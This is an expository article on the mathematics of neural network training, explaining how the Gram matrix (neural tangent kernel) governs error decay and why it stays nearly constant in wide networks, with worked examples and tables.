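# Gram-matrix stability in the training of overparameterised neural networks

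## Background: how training moves a network's predictions

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a score, using adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters until the outputs on a set of examples come close to the correct answers, called labels. Many modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more parameters than training examples. Gradient descent, the standard training method, often brings the training error of such networks to zero, even with random labels in place of the true ones.

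An overparameterised network has enough parameters for some setting of them to fit every training example, but it is harder to explain why gradient descent finds such a setting. The error is not a convex function of the parameters, so gradient descent could stall before the error reaches its minimum. One explanation uses the Gram matrix, a square table with one row and one column per training example. Each entry measures how a parameter change that corrects one example alters the output on another. If the matrix stays well conditioned during training, in a sense defined below using its eigenvalues, the error falls to zero at a predictable rate. One way to guarantee this is to show that the matrix barely changes, a property known as Gram-matrix stability.

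Two papers brought this idea into the theory of deep learning. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) covers networks of infinite width, where width is the number of units in a layer. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Póczos and colleagues, 2018) covers networks of large but finite width.

### From parameters to errors

Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network on input x, where θ is the list of its p parameters. The training set has n inputs x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ. Assume for simplicity that each output is a single number. The residual r is the vector of the n errors, rᵢ = f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ, and the square loss adds up their squares:

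L(θ) = ½ (r₁² + … + rₙ²)

Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly stepping against its gradient with step size η, θ(k+1) = θ(k) − η∇L(θ(k)). Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the parameters move continuously according to dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Actual training uses discrete steps, but gradient flow is easier to analyse, and most proofs in this field start with it.

The Jacobian J is the n-by-p matrix of derivatives of the n training outputs with respect to the p parameters. Row i is the gradient of the output on sample i. By the chain rule the gradient of the loss is Jᵀr, and the motion of the errors follows in two lines:

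dθ/dt = −Jᵀr

dr/dt = J (dθ/dt) = −JJᵀr = −Gr

The Gram matrix is the n-by-n matrix G = JJᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the output gradients at samples i and j. When training corrects the error on sample j, the output on sample i shifts in proportion to that entry. The outputs on two samples move almost together if their gradients are nearly parallel, and correcting one has no effect on the other if the gradients are perpendicular.

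The residual equation dr/dt = −Gr holds exactly at every moment for any model with differentiable outputs, whatever its width. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du et al., 2019) proves it by simple differentiation. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) proves it for two-layer networks, and the Lean proof assistant has checked that proof.

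For gradient descent with real steps the counterpart is approximate:

r(k+1) ≈ (I − ηG) r(k)

Here I is the identity matrix. The approximation ignores the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters, which contributes an error of order η² per step.

### What the eigenvalues of G decide

Suppose for now that G does not change. An eigenvector of G is a direction v that G only scales, so Gv = λv, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. Since G is symmetric, it has n perpendicular eigenvectors, and any residual splits into components along them. No eigenvalue can be negative, because vᵀGv equals the squared length of Jᵀv. If every eigenvalue is positive, G is positive definite, which for a Gram matrix is the same as being invertible.

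Along each eigenvector the residual equation becomes an equation for a single number, dc/dt = −λc, with solution c(t) = exp(−λt) c(0). Every component of the error therefore decays exponentially at its own rate. The smallest eigenvalue λmin belongs to the slowest component, which gives the bound

‖r(t)‖ ≤ exp(−λmin t) ‖r(0)‖

With discrete steps of size η, each step multiplies the component by 1 − ηλ, so the component shrinks as long as η is below 2/λmax, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue. Above that limit, each step overshoots zero by more than the fastest component's current size, and the error grows.

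Take two samples and three parameters, with output gradients (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Each gradient has squared length 2 and their inner product is 1, so G has 2 in both diagonal places and 1 in the other two. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 3, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1. If the errors at the start are r(0) = (3, 1), they split into 2·(1, 1) + 1·(1, −1), and gradient flow gives

r(t) = 2 exp(−3t) (1, 1) + exp(−t) (1, −1)

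| Time t | Error on sample 1 | Error on sample 2 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 0.35 | 1.40 | 0.00 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.47 | −0.27 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.005 |

The error on sample 2 reaches zero early, changes sign and then returns to zero, because the two samples share a parameter and correcting the large error on sample 1 also moves the prediction for sample 2. An individual error can grow for a while even though the total never does. In gradient descent with η = 0.1, the two components shrink by factors of 0.7 and 0.9 per step. With η = 0.7, the first factor would be −1.1 and training would diverge.

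Suppose the network's gradients on the two samples are nearly identical, each with length 1 and with an inner product of 0.99. The Gram matrix then has eigenvalues 1.99 and 0.01. Because it is so poorly conditioned, the network still learns the average of the two labels quickly, but the error in the predicted difference between them takes about 69 units of time to halve.

The eigenvalues are similarly spread out for real data. For 512 handwritten digits from MNIST, Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest eigenvalues in a very wide network as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first component of the error therefore decays about 42 times as fast as the second. This component is almost constant across the images, so training corrects the overall level of the network's outputs long before the network separates one digit from another. A guarantee based on λmin describes the worst case, and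 most of the error may vanish much sooner.

### Why there must be at least as many parameters as samples

G has the same rank as J, which is at most p because J has p columns. If p is less than n, some nonzero combination v of the residuals satisfies Jᵀv = 0, and no small parameter change can alter the error along v. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) point out in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* that the smallest eigenvalue of G is then zero at every parameter setting. So G can be invertible only if p ≥ n.

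The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because two identical inputs have identical gradients, which make G singular however many parameters the network has. For two-layer networks close to their random starting point, though, the condition is nearly sufficient. Montanari and Zhong (2020) proved in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* that, under technical assumptions, the gradients are linearly independent with high probability once the number of first-layer weights exceeds n by a logarithmic factor. The convergence theorems require far wider networks because their proofs must also control what happens after training starts.

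The same Jacobian also gives the p-by-p matrix JᵀJ, which acts on parameters, whereas JJᵀ acts on errors. The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues. In the example above, JᵀJ is a 3-by-3 matrix with eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0. The eigenvector for 0 is (1, −1, 1), and moving the parameters in this direction changes neither output to first order. An overparameterised network always has at least p − n linearly independent directions like this, so JᵀJ is never invertible.

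This matters because the classical theory of optimisation assumes strong convexity, meaning that the loss curves upward in every direction around a single minimum. When the outputs are linear in the parameters, the curvature of the square loss is exactly JᵀJ, so the loss of an overparameterised model cannot be strongly convex. The errors can still decay exponentially, because how they change during training depends on JJᵀ. Zhao (2026) makes the same point about ordinary least squares in *From Approximation to Emergence*: the predictions can remain controlled even though the parameters may be highly redundant.

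Where G is positive definite, gradient descent also cannot stall at a point with nonzero loss, which is a risk with non-convex losses. The squared length of the loss gradient is rᵀGr, which is at least λmin‖r‖², or 2λmin times the loss. The gradient is therefore zero only if every training error is zero. Optimisation theorists call this kind of inequality a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. In his survey *Fit without fear* (2021), Mikhail Belkin uses it in place of convexity for overparameterised models.

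### The linearised network and kernel regression

There is a model for which G really is fixed. The linearised network replaces the output by its first-order expansion around the starting parameters θ₀:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

This is a linear function of the parameters, though usually not of the input x. Its Jacobian is the same at all parameter values, so the exponential solution above is exact. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) gives formulas for the parameters and for the output on any input, at any time in training, which can be evaluated without running gradient descent.

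The output on a new input depends on the neural tangent kernel. This is the function K(x, x′) that gives the inner product of the output gradients at any two inputs; its values on the training set form G. Let k(x) be the list of the n values K(x, xᵢ). If the network starts with zero output everywhere, then after infinite training time the linearised network predicts

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ G⁻¹ y

This formula is kernel regression, a much older method that predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. In the two-sample example, an input with output gradient (0, 1, 0) has k(x) = (1, 1), and the prediction is one third of the sum of the two labels. Users of kernel regression normally choose the similarity measure by hand, but, as *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, here the architecture determines it.

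Of the many parameter settings that fit the data perfectly in the linearised model, gradient flow reaches the one closest to its starting point. In the example, it starts from the errors (3, 1) and changes the parameters by (−5/3, −4/3, 1/3). Adding any multiple of (1, −1, 1) to this change would fit the data equally well, but gradient flow never moves in that direction because every update is a combination of the rows of J.

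### The infinite-width result of 2018

Jacot and colleagues connected this fixed-kernel model to real networks. They studied fully connected networks of any depth with independent Gaussian starting weights, and divided the sum entering each unit by the square root of the number of units feeding it. They proved that, as the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity, the neural tangent kernel at random initialisation converges to a non-random function that depends only on the depth, the activation function (the nonlinear function that each unit applies) and the variance of the starting weights. They also proved that, in the same limit, the kernel stays at this function during training by gradient flow, uniformly over any fixed time interval from 0 to T.

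In the limit, the residual equation has a constant matrix, so its solution is the exponential one. The same paper also proves that the limiting kernel is positive definite for inputs on the unit sphere if the network has at least one hidden layer and a non-polynomial activation function. Under these conditions, every component of the training error decays.

Their experiments illustrate the limit with finite networks. They trained networks of width 500 and 10,000 for 200 steps and plotted the kernel before and after. The kernel grew visibly in the narrower network but stayed almost fixed in the wider one.

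The theorem has several limitations when applied to practical networks. It gives no minimum width for a network. It covers a fixed time T, whereas the training error reaches zero only as time goes to infinity, so it cannot by itself show that any one finite network fits its data. The proof sends the widths to infinity one layer after another, while real layers have comparable widths. The theorem also assumes a twice-differentiable activation function, which excludes the widely used ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Finally, it applies to gradient flow, not gradient descent with steps of practical size.

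Later work closed many of these gaps but required very large widths. Du and colleagues proved that the Gram matrix of a two-layer ReLU network of finite width stays close to its starting value throughout training. Arora and colleagues showed that a fully trained deep ReLU network with equally wide layers makes nearly the same predictions as kernel regression. Lee and colleagues covered gradient descent with discrete steps, as long as the learning rate η stays below 2/(λmin + λmax), where λmin and λmax are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the limiting matrix.

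### The Gram matrix moves

All of these results have to deal with the fact that G changes during training, because the Jacobian of a real network depends on its parameters. The exponential formula therefore no longer solves the residual equation. Training can still converge while G changes. The rate of change of ½‖r‖² is −rᵀGr, so if the smallest eigenvalue of G stays above some positive number λ throughout training, the error shrinks at least as fast as exp(−λt). This lower bound is hard to prove because it must hold along a training path that isn't known in advance, since the path depends on the errors and the errors depend on G.

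The two-parameter network f(x; a, w) = awx, trained on the single input x = 1, shows how much G can change during training. Its output gradient is (w, a), so G is the single number a² + w². If a = w = 1 initially and the label is 4, the error is −3. Gradient flow keeps a and w equal and stops at a = w = 2, which raises G from 2 to 8. If a = w = 10 initially and the label is 103, the error is again −3, but G rises only from 200 to 206. If a = w = 0 initially, G is zero and the parameters never move, even though there are two of them and only one sample.

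## Why the Gram matrix changes little near a solution

If the starting error is small enough, gradient flow reaches zero error before the parameters have moved far enough to make G ill-conditioned. The proof applies to any model whose outputs are smooth functions of its parameters, not only neural networks.

### The local convergence condition

Two numbers enter. The first is s, the smallest singular value of J at the starting point θ₀, so that the smallest eigenvalue of G there is s². The second is β, which limits how fast J can change:

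‖J(θ) − J(θ′)‖ ≤ β ‖θ − θ′‖

The norm of a matrix here is its largest singular value. A function that obeys such a bound is β-Lipschitz, and β measures how strongly the outputs curve as functions of the parameters. If β = 0, the model is linear in its parameters and G is constant. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) point out in *On the linearity of large non-linear models* that the converse also holds, so only a model that is linear in its parameters has an exactly constant tangent kernel.

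Suppose the parameters have moved a distance d from θ₀. Then J has changed by at most βd in norm. No singular value can change by more than the norm of the change in the matrix, so the smallest singular value is at least s − βd. Within distance s/(2β) of θ₀, the smallest singular value is at least s/2, so the smallest eigenvalue of G is at least s²/4.

The next step is to find how far gradient flow can travel inside this ball. The parameters move at speed ‖Jᵀr‖, and the rate of change of ½‖r‖² is −rᵀGr = −‖Jᵀr‖². Dividing by ‖r‖ gives

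d‖r‖/dt = −‖Jᵀr‖² / ‖r‖ ≤ −(s/2) ‖Jᵀr‖

The inequality holds because ‖Jᵀr‖ is at least (s/2)‖r‖ in the ball. So for every unit of distance the parameters travel, the error ‖r‖ falls by at least s/2. It starts at ‖r(0)‖ and cannot go below zero, which limits the path's length to 2‖r(0)‖/s.

To escape, the flow would have to cover a distance s/(2β) while still inside the ball. It cannot do so if 2‖r(0)‖/s is less than s/(2β), that is, if

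‖r(0)‖ < s²/(4β)

Under this condition the lower bound on G holds for all time, and ‖r(t)‖ ≤ exp(−s²t/4) ‖r(0)‖. Since the path has finite length, the parameters converge, and their limit is an interpolating minimiser, a setting with zero error on every training sample. The argument proves that such a point exists within 2‖r(0)‖/s of the start and does not need to assume it.

The change in G follows from the change in J. Writing J₀ and G₀ for the starting matrices,

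G − G₀ = J(J − J₀)ᵀ + (J − J₀)J₀ᵀ

‖G − G₀‖ ≤ (2‖J₀‖ + βd) βd

Substituting the longest possible path for d and dividing by ‖G₀‖ = ‖J₀‖² gives a relative change of at most 2ε + ε², where ε = 2β‖r(0)‖/s². If the ratio β‖r(0)‖/s² is 0.01, G changes by at most about 4%. If the ratio is just under 1/4, training still converges, but the bound allows a change of nearly 125%. Near-constancy of G therefore requires a much smaller ratio than convergence does. Liu and colleagues also argue that convergence and near-constancy are separate properties, and they construct wide networks that gradient descent provably trains even though the kernel moves far from its starting value.

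Using s − βd in place of s/2 along the whole path improves the factor 1/4 to 1/2, and no larger constant works. For example, the one-parameter model f(θ) = θ − θ²/2, started at θ = 0, has s = β = 1, and its output never exceeds 1/2. With label 1, gradient flow moves towards θ = 1, where the derivative is zero, and the error tends to −1/2. Adding parameters that have no effect on the output would make the model overparameterised without changing this result.

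*Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks* (Chatterjee, 2022) gives a criterion of the same kind for any nonnegative smooth loss. It compares the starting loss with the smallest value of ‖∇L‖²/L in a ball. With the ball and eigenvalue bound above, it reduces to exactly ‖r(0)‖ < s²/(4β). Chatterjee also proves a version for gradient descent with small steps and applies it to networks of fixed width and depth. The hidden weights start positive, the first-layer weights start at zero and the output weights are large. The initial output is therefore zero, so enlarging the output weights improves the conditioning of G without increasing the initial error. This application requires linearly independent training inputs, which rules out any dataset with more images than pixels per image.

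### A short path to a nearby solution

The bound on path length also constrains which solution training reaches. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, assume that the singular values of J lie between a and b in a ball around the start. They show that gradient descent with small enough steps then converges and travels at most ‖r(0)‖/a, which is the bound above with a = s/2. The outputs change by at most b per unit of distance, so any solution in the ball lies at least ‖r(0)‖/b from the start. The path is therefore at most b/a times as long as the straight line to the nearest solution, where the factor b/a reflects the conditioning of J. In a linear model, by comparison, gradient descent reaches the nearest solution exactly.

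Their analysis also shows why more data makes the condition ‖r(0)‖ < s²/(4β) harder to meet. The starting error typically grows like √n, and each added sample can only lower the smallest singular value. A randomly initialised network does not start with a small error, so it can meet the condition only if s²/β is large, and the usual way to achieve this is to make the network wide. For networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations, *Towards moderate overparameterization* (2019) combines the same theorem with estimates from random matrix theory to obtain convergence on typical data when the number of parameters exceeds a constant times n².

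### The surface of solutions

An overparameterised model that fits its data can usually fit it in infinitely many ways. If J has full row rank n at a solution, the implicit function theorem implies that the nearby solutions form a smooth surface of dimension p − n, because the n equations f(xᵢ; θ) = yᵢ remove n of the p degrees of freedom. The directions tangent to the surface at that solution are those that J sends to zero.

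For smooth activations, Sard's theorem implies that J has full rank at every solution for almost all label vectors. Cooper (2018) uses this in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* to prove that the set of zero-loss parameters is either empty or a smooth surface of dimension p − n, after an arbitrarily small change to the labels if necessary.

The shape of the loss around this surface comes from its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

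∇²L = JᵀJ + Σ rᵢ ∇²fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the output on sample i. At a solution every rᵢ is zero, so the sum vanishes and the Hessian is exactly JᵀJ. Since JᵀJ and G share their nonzero eigenvalues, the n eigenvalues of G at a full-rank solution are the curvatures of the loss perpendicular to the surface. The other p − n curvatures are along the surface and are zero.

Although the loss has no negative curvature at its minimum, it is generally not convex nearby. The minimisers of a convex function form a convex set, so the straight line between any two of them consists of minimisers. No piece of a curved surface, however small, has this property. Just off the surface, the residuals are no longer zero, and the second term of the Hessian can give the loss negative curvature in directions where JᵀJ contributes nothing. In *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and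 neural networks*, Liu, Zhu and Belkin prove that the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of a solution if J is nonzero there and the second-derivative matrix of at least one output has rank above 2n.

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality from the previous section does the work of convexity here. With a constant μ > 0, it reads

‖∇L‖² ≥ 2μL

Under gradient flow the loss L falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², so if it satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality ‖∇L‖² ≥ 2μL, it decays at least as fast as exp(−2μt). The inequality holds with μ = s²/4 in the ball used in the local argument. Unlike convexity, it allows the set of solutions to be curved.

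Rebjock and Boumal (2023), in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, prove that a twice continuously differentiable function satisfies the inequality around a local minimum exactly when the minimisers there form a smooth surface and the Hessian is positive in every direction perpendicular to it. The constant μ can be taken arbitrarily close to the smallest curvature in those directions. For a network at a full-rank solution, that curvature is the smallest eigenvalue of G.

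### Two parameters and one sample

The smallest useful example is f = uv, the two-parameter network of the previous section with its weights renamed, trained on one sample with target 1. Its solutions form the hyperbola uv = 1, which has dimension 2 − 1 = 1. G is again the sum of the squared weights, u² + v², and β = 1. At the solution (1, 1), G is 2 and the Hessian of the loss has eigenvalues 2 and 0. A short step away, at (1.1, 1.1), the eigenvalues are 2.63 and −0.21, so the loss is non-convex there.

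Gradient flow obeys du/dt = −rv and dv/dt = −ru, from which

d(u² − v²)/dt = −2ruv + 2ruv = 0

The difference u² − v² therefore never changes. It is conserved because of a symmetry in which multiplying u by a constant and dividing v by the same constant does not change the output. *Noether* (2021) derives similar conservation laws for consecutive weight matrices in linear networks.

This law lets us compute the final value of G without solving for the path. Since (u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4(uv)², and uv = 1 at the end of training, G grows from c² to √(c⁴ + 4) when training starts at (c, 0). Both starting points in the table have an initial error of −1.

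| | Start (3, 0) | Start (0.1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| β‖r(0)‖/s² | 0.11 | 100 |
| G at the start | 9 | 0.01 |
| G at the end | 9.22 | 2.00 |
| Final (u, v) | (3.02, 0.33) | (1.00, 1.00) |
| Distance moved | 0.33 | 1.35 |
| Distance moved by the linearised model | 0.33 | 10 |
| Time for the error to halve | 0.077 | 3.0 |
| The same with G frozen at its starting value | 0.077 | 69 |

The first starting point meets the local condition, and the linearised model describes the resulting run almost perfectly. The second misses the condition by a factor of 400, but its run still reaches zero error. It does so 23 times sooner than predicted from the starting G, because G grows during training. The local condition is therefore sufficient for convergence but far from necessary. Both runs have two parameters and one sample, so having more parameters than samples does not by itself keep G constant.

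The runs differ in scale. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) made this point about models in general in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. They call training lazy when the model stays close to its linearisation, and show that this happens if ‖r(0)‖ times the norm of the second derivative, divided by ‖J‖², is much less than 1. With a single sample, this quantity is the ratio in the first row of the table. If a smooth model's output starts at zero, multiplying the output by a large constant makes the ratio small, whatever the number of parameters.

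Gradient descent with finite steps only approximately conserves u² − v². One step of size η multiplies it by 1 − η²r², so the two weights become slightly more balanced. From (3, 0) with η = 0.1, G ends at 9.13 instead of the 9.22 that exact conservation would give. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) studies this effect at larger step sizes, where oscillations of the error push the weights towards flatter, more balanced solutions.

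### When the Jacobian loses rank

A singular G at the solution is not always harmful. A duplicated training image makes G singular everywhere, but if both copies have the same label, their errors are equal from the start. The residual then has no component along the eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, and the remaining eigenvalues determine how fast training converges. Rebjock and Boumal also treat this case. If J has the same rank k throughout a neighbourhood of the solutions, the solutions form a smooth surface of dimension p − k and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality still holds.

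Exponential convergence can fail when J loses rank at the solution. If the target in the example is changed to 0, the solutions are the two lines u = 0 and v = 0, which cross at the origin, where J is zero. From (1, 1) the weights stay equal and follow du/dt = −u³, so the error is 1/(1 + 2t). After 50 time units the error is about 0.01, and G has fallen from 2 to 0.02. No exponential bound on the error can hold, because its decay rate tends to zero.

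Such a start is exceptional. From (1, 0.9), the conserved difference is 0.19, so the flow ends on one of the lines away from the crossing, and the error eventually decays at rate 0.19. Changing the target from 0 to 0.01 removes the crossing and restores the smooth surface, as Cooper's theorem predicts, but convergence from (1, 1) is still slow because the final G is only 0.02.

Training can also stop before it reaches a solution, at a point where J loses rank. With target 1, training from (1, −1) goes straight to the origin, where the gradient vanishes and the error stays at −1. G is invertible at the start, where it equals 2, but falls to zero as training approaches the origin. Only starts on the line u = −v end like this. A parameter count in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* suggests that singular points become rarer as models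 grow, because requiring J to lose rank typically imposes p − n + 1 conditions on the parameters. The count does not show how close training passes to a singular point, and G can be badly conditioned near one.

### Cross-entropy and solutions at infinity

Everything so far used the square loss, which reaches its minimum at finite outputs, but classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy. For two classes with labels yᵢ = ±1, the loss on sample i is log(1 + exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ))), which is positive for every finite output and approaches zero only as yᵢf(xᵢ) goes to infinity. If the model can classify every sample correctly (for a linear classifier, this means the data are separable), enlarging its outputs always lowers the loss further, so no finite minimiser exists. The local argument then fails because it requires a solution at a finite distance.

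Weights can grow without changing G. For the linear model f = w with one sample labelled +1, the weight grows like log t and the loss falls like 1/t, while G stays at 1. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) show in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that for linear classifiers the direction of the weights still converges, very slowly, to the separator with the largest margin, where the margin is the distance to the closest training examples. Zhao compares this separator's role to that of the minimum-norm solution in linear regression.

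In a nonlinear model, the growing weights change G. Since u² − v² stays constant under any loss, the example started from (3, 0) has G = √(81 + 4f²), which increases without limit as the output f grows. G grows slowly, taking about 150 units of time to double, and by then the loss has fallen to 0.0004.

Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, prove that for fully connected and residual ReLU networks of any finite width, the kernel at some pair of inputs must at some time differ from its infinite-width limit by at least λ0/(2n²), where λ0 is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting Gram matrix. They argue by contradiction. If the kernel stayed close to its limit forever, the smallest eigenvalue of G would stay above a positive constant. The outputs on all training samples would then go to infinity, and so would the parameters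 and the kernel itself.

This gap does not shrink with width, but it is tiny when n is large, and Yu and colleagues leave open whether the kernel grows without bound. They trained a four-layer network of width 500 to separate odd from even MNIST digits for 100,000 passes through the data, and the kernel values they tracked kept growing without levelling off. The result is compatible with the theorem of Jacot and colleagues because that theorem covers a fixed training time. A wide classifier can stay close to its linearisation for as long as most people would train it and still move away from it eventually.

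With targets strictly between 0 and 1, the minimum is again at a finite distance. If the target probability for the example's class is 0.9 instead of 1, the loss is smallest at f = log 9 ≈ 2.2, and G stops at 10.0 when training starts from (3, 0).

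## How width and scaling decide whether the Jacobian moves

Width can help a network meet the local condition ‖r(0)‖ < s²/(4β) by making s² large relative to β, the bound on how fast the Jacobian changes. This works only for some architectures and only with suitable output scaling.

### Four separate statements

Short accounts of Gram-matrix stability tend to run several claims together. *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (2026) has a typical version: the parameters of a sufficiently wide network stay close to their starting values, the linearised network is a good approximation, and the kernel is approximately constant. This wording leaves open what "close" means and which property causes which. Four statements need separating:

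- Each individual weight moves little.
- The whole weight vector moves little, in Euclidean distance.
- G is nearly constant.
- G stays positive definite.

If the weight vector moves only a little, so does each weight, because no single weight can move farther than the vector does. The converse is false. If a million weights each move by 0.001, the vector moves by 1.

The relative change in J depends on the distance the parameter vector moves, multiplied by the curvature β and divided by the size of J. The distance alone therefore doesn't determine whether G stays constant. Gradient flow on the one-parameter model f(θ) = sin(100θ), started at θ = 0 with label 0.8, moves θ by less than 0.01, yet G falls from 10,000 to 3,600. In the model f(θ) = θ with label 100, θ moves by 100 while G stays at 1.

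A nearly constant G that starts positive definite stays so as long as ‖G − G₀‖ is smaller than the smallest eigenvalue of G₀, because no eigenvalue can move by more than ‖G − G₀‖. For the poorly conditioned matrix with eigenvalues 1.99 and 0.01, a change of 1% in norm could already make G singular.

The Gram matrix can change while remaining positive definite, as it did for the network awx, where G rose from 2 to 8. In Zhao's account, the wide-network proofs rely on small parameter movement to keep the kernel positive definite.

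### Why a wide network is nearly linear

Liu and colleagues trace the near-constancy of G to the second derivatives of the network's output. Their simplest case is a two-layer network with m hidden units, a single number x as input and fixed output weights vᵢ = ±1:

f(x; w) = (1/√m) Σ vᵢ σ(wᵢx)

The trainable weights wᵢ start as independent standard normal numbers, and σ is a smooth activation function such as tanh. The factor 1/√m keeps the initial output at order 1, because m terms of random sign have a sum of size about √m.

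The derivative of the output with respect to wᵢ is (1/√m) vᵢ σ′(wᵢx) x, so the squared length of the gradient is

‖∇f‖² = (x²/m) Σ σ′(wᵢx)²

This is an average over the units, and it approaches a fixed positive number as m grows. Each entry of the gradient is only about 1/√m, but there are m of them.

The second derivatives behave differently. Each term of f contains a single weight, so differentiating with respect to two different weights gives zero. The Hessian of the output (the previous section used the Hessian of the loss) is therefore diagonal, with entries

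Hᵢᵢ = (1/√m) vᵢ σ″(wᵢx) x²

The norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry in absolute value, so ‖H‖ is at most x² max|σ″| / √m. For inputs with several coordinates, each unit contributes a block instead of a single entry, and the same bound holds with ‖x‖² in place of x².

The gradient has m entries of size 1/√m, so its length is of order 1. The Hessian is diagonal with entries of the same size, so its norm is the size of its largest entry, which is of order 1/√m. The Hessian's norm is this small only because its off-diagonal entries are zero. If all m² entries were equal to 1/√m, the norm would be √m, and the network would become less linear as m grew.

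Liu and colleagues express this using two vector norms. The Euclidean norm is the ordinary length, and the maximum norm is the largest coordinate in absolute value. The derivatives of the output with respect to the hidden units, vᵢ/√m, form a vector whose Euclidean norm, which controls the size of the gradient, is 1, and whose maximum norm, which controls the Hessian, is 1/√m.

The table shows the effect for tanh with x = 1 and a starting error of 1. The distances are for the linearised network, and the last column gives a bound on how much the gradient changes over that distance.

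| Width m | Gradient length | Bound on Hessian norm | Distance moved by the weight vector | Most that one weight moves | Bound on relative change in gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.077 | 1.47 | 0.22 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 0.0077 | 1.47 | 0.022 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.68 | 0.00077 | 1.47 | 0.0022 | 0.17% |

The weight vector moves the same distance at every width. Liu and colleagues show that it has to, since the output cannot change faster than its gradient allows:

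‖θ − θ₀‖ ≥ |f(x; θ₀) − y| / max‖∇f‖

With an error and a gradient of order 1, the weights move a Euclidean distance of order 1 from their starting point, however many parameters the network has. G stays nearly constant because the Hessian is small throughout a ball of any fixed radius once the network is wide enough, not because the weights stay close to where they started.

The distance the weights move also depends on how the network is parameterised. Many practical networks give the weights a starting variance of 1/m and leave out the factor 1/√m. The Euclidean distance then shrinks like 1/√m, but the gradient is √m times larger and the Hessian m times larger, so the relative change in J is of order 1/√m under either convention.

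### Small changes that add up

The gap between the two norms also matters for judging whether a very wide network changes internally. In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on part of the text8 corpus and measured how far the outputs of the last hidden layer moved. At width 10,000, the layer moved by 4.9 in Euclidean norm, while the largest change in any single unit averaged 0.096. At width 30,000, the figures were 10.6 and 0.14.

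St-Arnaud and colleagues conclude that the division into lazy training and feature learning may be too simple. Their measurements show that tiny changes in single units can add up to a substantial change in the layer. But the largest single-unit change grew with width, although the theory predicts that it should shrink, so the two widths they measured don't show the limiting behaviour. Under the 1/√m scaling, the length of the hidden vector also grows like √m, so a change of fixed length is a vanishing fraction of that length, even though it is enough to change the output.

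Zhu encountered the question of which norm to use while formalising the theory in Lean. The usual estimate of the gap between a network and its linearisation is half the norm of the Hessian times the square of the distance the parameters move. Both factors must be measured in the same norm. In the Euclidean norm, the Hessian is of order 1/√m and the distance is of order 1, so the gap is of order 1/√m.

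In the maximum norm, a movement of size 1 can shift every weight by 1 at once. Zhu's network trains both layers, so its Hessian has mixed terms that pair each output weight with the incoming weights of the same unit. If all m pairs move together, these terms add up to about √m. With a bound of order 1 on the distance, the estimate becomes √m, which is useless.

Zhu points out that the network may still be close to its linearisation even though this proof fails. The failure also depends on the crude bound on distance. The convergence theorem in the same paper shows that no unit moves by more than order 1/√m, and with this bound the maximum-norm estimate is √m × (1/√m)², which is again 1/√m.

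Lean has checked the Euclidean bound on the Hessian and the resulting bound on the gap, though the bound on the gap takes the decay of the error and the size of the output weights as assumptions. The maximum-norm calculation has not been checked in Lean. The Lean files also contain an older maximum-norm version of the linearisation bound, which assumes a Hessian of order 1/√m. By Zhu's calculation, no constant independent of width can satisfy that assumption near typical points, so the theorem is valid but not useful there.

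### How width enlarges the region where training can finish

The constant β in the local condition refers to the whole Jacobian, which has one row per sample. In the two-layer network with a smooth activation, each row changes by at most C/√m per unit of distance, where C is the largest value of |σ″| times ‖x‖². The norm of a matrix is at most the square root of the sum of its squared row lengths, so for n samples

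β ≤ C √(n/m)

The order √(n/m) is the worst case, which occurs when the inputs are nearly identical and all the rows change together.

The local argument guarantees convergence if a path of length 2‖r(0)‖/s fits within a radius s/(2β) of the start. By the bound on β, this radius is at least (s/2C)√(m/n), while the path length does not grow with m. Making the network four times as wide thus doubles the guaranteed radius and leaves the required path as it was. The path fits inside the region once

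m > 16 C² n ‖r(0)‖² / s⁴

With 100 samples, C = 1, ‖r(0)‖ = 10 and s² = 0.1, this comes to 16 million hidden units. Keeping G nearly constant requires even more, because the bound on its relative change falls as 1/√m, so reducing the bound tenfold requires a hundred times the width. None of this applies directly to ReLU networks, because ReLU has no second derivative at zero.

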